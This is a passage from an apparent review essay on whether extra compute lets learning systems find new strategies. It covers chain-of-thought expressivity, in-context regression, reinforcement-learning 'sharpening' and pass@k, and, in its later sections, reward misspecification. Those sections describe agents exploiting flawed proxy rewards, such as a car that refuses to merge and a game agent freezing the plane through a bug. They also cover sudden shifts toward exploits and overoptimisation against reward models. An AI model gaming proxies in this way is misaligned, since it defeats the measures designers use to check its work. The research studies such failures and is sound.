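Finzi and colleagues consider this case uncommon. With natural data and realistic budgets, they expect more compute to reveal more structure. They derive this trend by assuming that larger models learn more from each example and that scaling only the model or only the data has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the amount of structure a model can extract from a fixed dataset approaches a ceiling as compute grows.

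Epiplexity measures how much a learner can extract, but not what it extracts. A rise in epiplexity could come from better grammar, better chess or a better model of how graders score answers. Such a rise supports the premise that new hypotheses become reachable, but it doesn't show whether any of them would surprise the designers.

### What written steps let a transformer compute

The looped model did better because it could write down intermediate results. A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. If it must answer at once, it can therefore do only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the problem is. Writing intermediate steps lets it do more, because each new token adds another pass through the layers and the model can read the earlier steps back.

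A ball is hidden under one of five cups, and the task is to find it after a list of a thousand swaps. Someone who writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to make one easy update at a time. A transformer that answers at once has to combine all thousand swaps in a few layers. It can do some of this in parallel, but under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

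Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the gain depends on the number of written steps. If it grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve any problem that, like the cups, requires one pass through the input and a fixed amount of memory. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (The last two results assume a slightly modified architecture.)

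If we treat the learner as a function from a question to a final answer, more running time therefore enlarges a transformer's hypothesis class as well as helping it search a fixed set of answers. By writing out steps, the transformer can compute functions that no setting of the same network's weights could compute in a single pass. Increasing model size also enlarges the class, but longer training does not.

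These theorems are about what some setting of the weights can do, and they don't guarantee that training finds that setting. In the rule 54 experiment, the looped model did worse than the direct one until it had enough compute to use its extra steps.

### Transformers that went beyond their training tasks

In 2023, a much simpler problem gave the first clear picture of a network leaving the predictor that its training data called for. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights, w. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of inputs x and outputs

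$$y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

and had to predict the next output. Learning a task from examples in the input like this, without any change to the network's own weights, is called in-context learning.

The training data used only M different tasks, drawn once from a normal distribution. Raventós and colleagues varied M and then tested each transformer both on its training tasks and on new ones from the same distribution. The setting is useful because two ideal predictors have exact formulas. A Bayesian learner that considers only the M training tasks estimates the hidden weights as

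$$\hat w_{\text{seen}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples. A Bayesian learner that considers every possible task uses ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while pulling its weights slightly toward zero:

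$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here X and y collect the inputs and outputs of the examples.

Suppose each task has one hidden weight, its slope. The training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, and a new task has a slope of 5. After ten typical examples with a noise variance of 0.25, the first predictor assigns nearly all its probability to a slope of 3, its closest hypothesis, while ridge regression estimates about 4.9.

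The training objective favoured the first predictor, the Bayesian learner for the training tasks, because it has the lowest possible loss on those tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched this predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they began to depart from it, doing much better than it on new tasks and somewhat worse on the training tasks. At around 32,000 training tasks, the larger of the two main models predicted new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

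Poor memory alone does not seem to explain the transformer's performance on new tasks. If a transformer remembered each training task only roughly, its predictions would blur together and might happen to cover some new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by giving the Bayesian learner a blurred version of every training task, with the amount of blur chosen to work best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better.

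### Longer training on each side of the threshold

The most informative result came from training on more examples of the same tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that when the number of tasks was below a threshold, more examples brought the transformer closer to the Bayesian predictor for those tasks. Above the threshold, more examples brought it closer to ridge regression and improved its predictions on new tasks. One would expect more examples to bring it closer to the Bayesian predictor for any number of tasks.

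The threshold was about 2,900 tasks (2^11.5) for a four-layer model and between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks (2^14 to 2^15) for a wider, eight-layer one. For the larger model, the threshold was the same whether the extra examples came from larger batches or from more training steps.

Below the threshold, the small model typically approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away. The turning point came later with more tasks, and quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the training time before it. With enough tasks, there was no turning point even after two million steps, four times the usual training length.

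So the same increase in compute can have opposite effects. Longer training made the small model better at solving new tasks when it had ten thousand training tasks, but with only a thousand, the model eventually lost much of that ability, even though its weights could still represent it.

Adding layers or width to the small model raised the threshold, so it needed more varied data before it would generalise. Extra width made no difference to the larger model. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

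Later theory reproduces the main pattern. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) solves a simplified transformer exactly and derives a transition from memorising the training tasks to solving new ones as the number of tasks grows. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which follows training over time, training loss falls while test loss rises with 10 tasks, but both fall with 100.

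### Tasks from outside the training region

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the old ones, so they were only mildly novel. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, excluded a whole region of tasks from training. They treated each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions and trained transformers only on points within some angle of a pole. They then tested the models on the rest of the sphere, including points almost opposite the pole.

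A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the training region can't do well on tasks outside that region, since it gives them zero probability. When the region extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the transformers were good only at tasks inside it. When it extended further, they did about equally well on tasks inside and outside it. With noisy outputs, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

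In ten dimensions, a region of 120 degrees leaves out only about 6% of the sphere, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. But in three dimensions it leaves out a quarter, and the change still came at about 120 degrees. The change depended on the variety of the training tasks and not on depth, since it came at the same angle in transformers with two, three and ten layers.

In other work that Goddard and colleagues review, transformers mostly failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the new tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks. A network's success beyond its training tasks in one direction is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

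### A preference for simple solutions

Why would a network learn ridge regression at all, when memorising the tasks gives a lower training loss? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat training itself as Bayesian updating between two hypotheses, a predictor M that memorises the training tasks and a predictor G that generalises to all tasks. After N training steps, the log odds are

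$$\ln\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C$$

ΔL is how much more memorising lowers the training loss than generalising does, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence accumulates. Early in training, the penalty is larger and the network generalises. Later, the advantage in loss can outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorising.

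More tasks delay the change because they lengthen the list to memorise and shrink the advantage of memorising it. If α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and ΔC is 100, the odds are even after a million steps. If more tasks double the penalty ΔC and halve the advantage γΔL, the odds are even after 16 million steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the outputs of transformers at many stages of training without looking at the networks' weights. They fitted only three numbers, the third of which sets how strongly complexity counts. They tested the method on regression, a classification problem and guessing the contents of urns, and in regression their predictions explained 97% of the variance on average. The method works partly because two predictors account for nearly all behaviour in these problems, and the researchers acknowledge that other problems may need more predictors.

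Their account conflicts with that of Raventós and colleagues on what happens above the threshold. In the urn problem, even transformers trained on many tasks moved slowly toward memorising. On this view, no number of tasks ensures that longer training always helps, because adding tasks only delays the shift to memorising. The shift might never happen in practice if the two predictors give nearly the same answers. The regression experiments may have been too short to show the drift, but the urn results don't establish that.

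Researchers also disagree about whether to call the behaviour above the threshold Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be Bayesian for a learner whose prior favours simple predictors. Both agree that the network's predictions differ from those that would be best based on the training distribution alone.

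The preference for simplicity matters to the argument from scale because it keeps a network from adopting many complicated strategies that its weights could encode. Wurgaft and colleagues find that this preference weakens with size, since networks with wider layers had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorised more. In this case, the extra strategy that greater size made accessible followed the training data more closely but worked less well elsewhere.

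### Hypotheses that training cannot find

A learner won't necessarily find a strategy just because it is simple, either. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small secret key into a long string of bits. If such generators are secure, as most cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time learner can predict the string noticeably better than chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the string has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A network that contained the generator and the key could predict every bit, but training on the output wouldn't produce such a network.

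A learner can reach some hypotheses only with a lot of compute. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the model. The best strategy is to consider all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden cells and discard those that don't fit. The models' losses approached the best possible value, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h.

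That experiment also supports the argument from scale in one respect. The program that made the data only ran the rule forwards and hid some cells, whereas a good predictor had to make inferences. Finzi and colleagues found the same with sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. When they gave the model only some of the probabilities, it first learned to use those and later to infer the others from the sequence. A network that predicts data well can thus learn a procedure that played no part in making the data, and designers who only ask how the data arose would miss it.

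### Do language models search over programs?

An ideal learner could use extra compute in the way that the limited versions of AIXI do, by considering longer programs and running them for longer. Some researchers argue that language models approximate such a learner. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject this. (Solomonoff induction is the prediction rule inside AIXI.)

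They argue mainly from the training objective. A language model minimises its average log loss, which is lowest when its forecasts best match the distribution of the training text. This objective doesn't list programs or give short ones more weight. With the data, architecture and objective fixed, extra compute brings the model closer to the same optimum, whereas in a search over programs it can add a new hypothesis.

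Zenil and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They accept that a network might learn to run program-like procedures, or even a limited form of program search, and argue only that the objective doesn't guarantee it. They also exempt frontier systems such as Fable and Astra, which in their view combine language models with explicit construction and testing of models. Getting closer to a fixed optimum can still change what a learner does. The regression transformers went from generalising to memorising while the objective and its optimum stayed the same, so their effective hypothesis class changed.

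Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of openly available language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted sequences made up of three different digits, for which the researchers had listed 177,591 simple programs. The benchmark was a forecaster that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A Bayesian mixture that gives this forecaster a weight of 0.1 can fall at most 3.32 bits behind it, because of the same inequality that limits any Bayesian learner's total log loss. Each model was compared with the benchmark after 24 digits of the sequence on which that model did worst. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128.

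This shows that the models lack that particular guarantee. It is weaker evidence about program search in general, because a mixture could give the counting forecaster a smaller weight and fall further behind it. Over 256 digits, three models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the counting forecaster, as such a mixture would.

The researchers conclude that they have not established an effect of model size in either direction. On a scale where 0 means favouring short programs as the ideal mixture does and 1 means ignoring program length, one family of models fell from 1.42 to 0.08 as it grew from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Another rose from 0.70 to 1.63 between 2 and 31 billion, so testing only one family would have suggested a clear trend. Much of the first family's improvement disappeared when the researchers put spaces between the digits.

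### When the larger class includes the intended task

So far the argument has treated a larger class as a source of surprises. It can also be a cure. Adding hypotheses can't increase the distance from the truth to the closest one:

$$\min_{h\in H'} D(q\,\|\,p_h)\;\le\;\min_{h\in H} D(q\,\|\,p_h)\qquad\text{if } H\subseteq H'$$

If the larger class H′ includes the truth, the learner is no longer misspecified. Odd behaviour caused by the wrong model, like the monopolist's endless price changes, may then disappear.

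Zenil and colleagues showed this in another experiment with the evidence held fixed. For each of 48 hidden rules for generating bits, they gave a program search the first 16 bits of the sequence and had it predict the next 64. When they raised the limit on program length from 4 to 26 bits, more of the true rules became available and the predictions improved. At the highest limit, an equal-weight average of all programs that fitted the first 16 bits was right 75% of the time. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

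The comparison favors the search, because the researchers built its list of 11,250 rules and made sure that the true ones were on it. Even so, the average reproduced the whole continuation correctly for only 17% of the rules. Many programs agree on 16 bits and differ later. Adding the true hypothesis to the class doesn't ensure that the learner will pick it out. As Grünwald and Langford's lucky classifiers show, a learner with a true or nearly true hypothesis may keep preferring others.

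The regression experiments give a more realistic version of the optimistic case. If the designers wanted a system that solves any linear regression, they got it from a finite list of tasks, but only when the list had enough different tasks to pass the threshold. Below the threshold, the network could already reach the intended solution, and more compute on the same data moved it away from that solution.

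This makes the variety of a system's training data as important to judging it as the amount of compute used. A developer who increases both has some reason to hope the system will learn the intended task. If compute grows but the training tasks stay narrow, the system is more likely to fit those tasks and their peculiarities more closely.

None of this fixes a flawed proxy reward. If a larger class let the lamp learner model the circuit as well as the colours, the learner would find the late press by searching its own predictions, before ever trying it.

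## Checking whether reinforcement learning finds strategies the base model lacked

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns only from scores on its own answers. Researchers disagree about whether these scores can teach it a strategy that the base model lacked. Part of the disagreement is over how rare a strategy must be to count as missing.

### How rewarded answers become common

Typically, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward r, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

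$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its A is 2.65 and the other seven have an A of −0.38 each, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

An answer that the model never samples can therefore never be reinforced. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, quote this as a theorem from the first work on the "invisible leash", the idea that a base model limits what reinforcement learning can reach. If q is the base model's distribution over answers and π is the trained model's, then

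$$\text{supp}(\pi)\subseteq\text{supp}(q)$$

where the support, supp, is the set of answers with a probability above zero.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out almost nothing. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every token, and hence every finite answer, some positive probability. The base model's support therefore already includes every proof and computer program short enough for it to write.

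### Formal and practical reach

The useful question is how often a strategy turns up. If one sample shows it with probability s, then n independent samples show it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

A strategy that a model produces with a probability of one in a million turns up at least once in 10,000 samples about 1% of the time, in a million samples 63% of the time, and in 10 million almost always. Drawing more samples makes the model more likely to produce rare strategies in practice without changing the set of strategies it can produce.

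Once sampling has found the strategy, reinforcement learning can make it common. Doubling the strategy's odds twenty times raises its probability from one in a million to about one in two.

How soon training samples a rare strategy depends on how many problems the strategy works for. Suppose each training step samples 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 answers in all. If a strategy works on every problem and appears in one of every million answers, training will sample it about once every 244 steps. If it works on only one problem and appears at the same rate in answers to that problem, finding it will take about 62,500 passes through the training set on average. Training therefore has far more chances to find a flaw in a checker that grades every problem than a trick that solves only one.

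Training can also build a rare strategy from parts. If a hard problem needs three shortcuts and the model uses each with probability 1%, it will use all three about once in a million attempts. But if some easier problems need only one of the shortcuts, the model will solve those about once in a hundred attempts, and training can reinforce each shortcut separately. Once each reaches 50%, the model will use all three 12.5% of the time. The calculation for a fixed model can therefore greatly underestimate what training will find.

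### What pass@k measures

The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes the checker. Researchers draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 64, for example, pass@8 is 24%.

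Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at a large k shows roughly which problems a model can practically solve. The two can rank models differently. Suppose a trained model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while its base model solves every problem one time in ten. The trained model leads by 50% to 10% on a single attempt, but the base model leads with seven or more attempts.

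A base model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. The sampling settings can also hide strategies. Many of these tests use a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. If the odds of choosing one of two tokens are 1 to 1,000 at a temperature of 1, they fall to 1 to 100,000 at 0.6. The tests also discard the least likely tokens at each step, which would remove the less likely token here. Training often uses higher temperatures, so it can find strategies that the tests would never show.

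Luck has the opposite effect. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition used in many of these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts per problem, and nearly all of them with 8,192.

### Evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

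They also followed one model through training on 2,000 competition problems. On separate test problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. People in the debate call this pattern sharpening, meaning that a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. But learning from a stronger model's written reasoning did help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

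Lucky guesses don't seem to explain most of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Programming tests, where guessing is nearly impossible, showed the same pattern.

It is less clear why reinforcement learning should make a model stop solving problems it could solve before. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k can't fall under an idealised version, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor of at least 1. Real training works from a few samples and adjusts weights that all problems share, so reinforcing one problem's answers can presumably make another problem's correct answers rarer.

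### Long training on many kinds of task

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, argues that longer training can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model misses even with extensive sampling. According to Wu and colleagues, *ProRL* holds that sharpening alone occurs only where the base model was already well trained.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained the model. The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, and the researchers periodically replaced that copy with a recent version so the model could move further from where it started. Its average score on logic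 puzzles rose by 54.8 percentage points, partly because it learned to put answers in the required format.

Wu and colleagues tested the published models against the starting model, after adjusting the checker to accept more answer formats. They gave both models the same number of attempts, up to 16,384 on some puzzles. The results differed by puzzle:

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Starting model, most attempts | Trained model, most attempts |
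|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Planning box moves | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the graph-colouring puzzle, the gap between the starting model and the trained model depends heavily on the number of attempts. With two attempts, the starting model solved nothing and the trained model solved 98%. With 4,096 attempts, the starting model solved 90%. The box-planning puzzle is better evidence that training extended what the model can solve in practice, because the trained model was still well ahead after 16,384 attempts.

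Outside these puzzles, Wu and colleagues compared the models on 3,404 questions. A later version of the trained model solved 48 that the starting model missed, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these changes are noise, because a model with a one in k success rate on a question has only a 63% chance of solving it in k attempts, but noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

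Luck may account for some of the losses in mathematics. The trained model gave a narrower range of final answers, so it had fewer chances to hit the right one by accident. But it also lost more programming problems than it gained, and luck is a poor explanation for those losses.

The test also can't show much improvement in mathematics, since the starting model already solved over 99% of the questions on one benchmark and all of them on another. Pass@k would miss a new method for a problem that the base model could already solve another way. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) finds that a base model's internal activity carries information about which of several strategies it is using. Some of these strategies may rarely appear in ordinary sampling.

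### A grammar in which new strategies can be traced

It is hard to establish that a strategy is new to a commercial base model, because nobody knows everything the model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer on an artificial language. Each of the language's 20 letters can expand into certain strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. A contraction reverses an expansion, so *qs* can become *a*. The pretraining data consisted of random chains in which each step was a single expansion or contraction.

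In reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a word to one target letter using at most 256 tokens. For example, it could contract "ndiq" to "qiq", then "qs", then "a". On harder problems, even the shortest solution that made one contraction at a time exceeded the token limit, so the model needed shortcuts it had never seen in pretraining. One type, which the researchers call a macro, combines successive contractions, such as going directly from "nds" to "a". Another makes separate contractions at once, such as going from "ndiq" to "qs".

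The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained on only the three easier levels.

Because the grammar is known, the researchers could classify every step. At first, most of the model's successes used single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single contractions at around 12,500. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had used earlier in training, so it had built up a stock of methods.

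The reward checked only the format and the final letter, which meant that a solution with an invalid step could still earn full marks. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that imitates successful answers and ignores failures. The imitator learned faster at first, then stalled and kept making many invalid steps. GRPO made fewer, and the researchers explain this with a simple comparison. Suppose n of G answers succeed, and a given step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO makes the step more common if

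$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

is positive and less common if it is negative. If an invalid step appears in one of two successes and both of two failures, the result is −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. The imitator copies it from the successful answer. This protects a model only from bad steps that fail more often than they succeed. An invalid step that reliably earned the reward would spread like any other.

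Pretraining also affected how many macros the model developed. It developed far fewer when the pretraining data had the same overall share of contractions but they were less likely to follow one another. The model needed practice at sequences of contractions before it could learn to compress them.

The study shows that reinforcement learning can assemble methods that were absent from the pretraining data and make problems practical to solve for the first time. It doesn't show that the base model had zero chance of solving the hardest problems. The two hardest levels each had 16 problems, with 16,384 attempts per level. If the base model succeeded on an average of one in 10,000 attempts, it would still have no successes at a given level about a fifth of the time.

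Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, which had to simplify logical circuits. There were four levels of 40 problems each, all too long to solve one step at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at the four levels within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. It also used a related shortcut that training had never required, correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, but never managed a shortcut with a different structure.

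### What larger training runs could change

More training produces more samples, which can include rarer strategies, but the additional updates can make the model's answers less varied. In the run that Yue and colleagues followed, the loss of variety outweighed the benefit of more samples. When they raised the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k at large k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They leave open whether larger runs would reverse that.

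Their results are good evidence about common training methods on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They don't show that much larger runs with more varied tasks would also fail to find new strategies, especially since the grammar model found its new methods only after thousands of iterations. The evidence for new strategies is also incomplete. NVIDIA's long run covered one small model and changed the tasks, training length and algorithm together, so any of these changes could explain the gains. The grammar experiment shows that new methods can emerge when easier problems lead up to harder ones and a tight length limit rewards shortcuts, but not how often ordinary training has these features.

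Among the text-only models that Wu and colleagues tested, the two with 14 billion parameters changed least. One gained 8 questions out of 2,950 and lost 23, and the other gained 16 and lost 23. The models also differed in their starting models and training methods, so these results don't show an effect of size.

Developers can also change the base model between runs. If an expensive run finds a rare strategy, they can train the next model to imitate the successful answers, as Yue and colleagues' result on learning from a stronger model suggests. The next run would then start with that strategy already common, even if it was out of practical reach for the earlier base model.

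### Tools, memory and new observations

So far, the model has written every token of its answer, but a tool adds text that the model didn't have to produce. Lin and Xu illustrate the difference with a function that outputs a random string of m bits. A model that can call the function only has to write the call, while a model without access can only guess the string and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

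They also compared a trained model that could run Python code with an untrained model limited to text, giving each 256 attempts at 512 hard mathematics problems. Only the trained model solved 15.4% of the 512 problems, and only the untrained model solved another 1.8%. This shows the combined effect of tools and training, but not how much the training contributed. A fairer test of reinforcement learning gives the base model the same tool. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) tests base and trained models with and without code, and finds that code raises pass@k.

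Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave the base and trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model the same search tool. They varied the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may need to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality, so extra attempts with one search each can't replace the second search.

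With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches in each attempt, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions that needed linked searches, and the base model solved 77. Training gained five questions that the base model had missed and lost one that it had solved. It also gained five and lost one on questions that needed two separate searches, so these totals don't support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that the expansion is specific to tasks with linked searches. Both differences could be chance. If training had no real effect, six changes would split at least five to one in its favour about 11% of the time. On mathematics without the tool, training gained three problems and lost three.

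Memory also changes the calculation, because the formula for rare strategies assumes independent attempts. Someone guessing a four-digit code at random has a 63% chance of finding it within 10,000 tries, but is certain to find it if they remember which codes have failed. If the lock also clicks whenever a digit is right, 40 tries are enough. An agent that keeps notes and sees how its environment responds can therefore find a strategy even when pass@k, measured on independent attempts, implies that doing so would take far more attempts than it has.

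## Testing exploitation by varying one resource at a time

A learner that finds new strategies may use them to do its intended task better or to score well without doing the task. To find out which outcome extra compute favours, researchers need both the proxy reward, on which the learner trains, and a separate measure of what the designers wanted, on which it never trains. They keep both scoring methods fixed, train several versions of the learner that differ in one resource, such as size or training time, and check whether the two scores move together.

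For the lamp learner, the true score could be the number of correct presses before the flash. If faster versions score higher on both measures, speed helps them forecast. If matching presses rise to 100% while correct presses before the flash fall to zero, the extra speed has let them press late.

The true score has to be easy enough to calculate for every copy, so nearly all of these experiments use simulations, artificial graders or small models.

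### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained reinforcement learning agents on these proxies, varying the number of parameters in the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

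| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true score? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | |
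| COVID-19 | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No | |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic case, the agent controls a car joining a busy road. The designers want short commutes, but they reward the average speed of all the cars. With a small network, the agent merges and slows the traffic a little. With a larger one, it stops the car before merging, which keeps the main road moving but leaves its passengers stuck. Suppose there are 20 cars on the main road. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 can travel at 30, and the average over all 21 rises to 28.6.

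Larger networks did worse on the true score in five of the nine cases. We can't infer from this how often it happens in general, because the researchers chose the flaws and three of the five cases come from one traffic simulator. The count also depends on which goal is the true one. The larger insulin networks lowered patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because they judge it for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient who wanted the safest treatment would call it an improvement.

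Greater skill sometimes raised both scores. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true score was the ordinary game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

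Pan and colleagues varied three other resources. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true scores both rose at first, and then the true score fell. Larger networks had done no harm with that kind of flaw, so network size and training time can have different effects. In the traffic simulation, they gave the agent finer control over its acceleration, and in the COVID-19 simulation, they gave it more test results. The true score fell in both simulations, though only slightly in the COVID-19 one, while the proxy stayed about the same, so the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline.

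### Sudden drops

In four of the five harmful cases, the true score dropped sharply at a particular network size, and the agent's behaviour changed with it. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. In the COVID-19 simulation, for example, the larger network imposed strict rules much earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public would have faced strict rules with few visible signs of illness.

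A learner's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability improves gradually. Suppose an honest strategy earns a proxy score and a true score of 10 at every network size. An exploit has a true score of 1, and its proxy score depends on how well the network can carry it out. That proxy score is 5 with a thousand parameters and rises by 2 with each tenfold increase. Up to 100,000 parameters, the exploit's proxy score is at most 9, so training favours the honest strategy. At a million parameters it is 11, so training favours the exploit. The learner's proxy score then rises from 10 to 11, and its true score falls from 10 to 1. Extrapolating from the three smaller networks would have predicted a true score of 10.

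Checking that the proxy and the true score usually agree gives little protection. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two had a clear positive correlation, even in fully trained agents that exploited the difference. They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. Each of the three detectors they report did about as well as chance, or only slightly better, on at least one of five tasks.

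### Compute for the optimiser and compute for the grader

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against such a network before the answers get worse. Collecting human judgments for every run would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices and optimised a language model against each of them. They treated the large model's score, which they call the gold score, as the true score.

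They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far the result had moved from the starting model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

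The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast the answers improve at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation offsets that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

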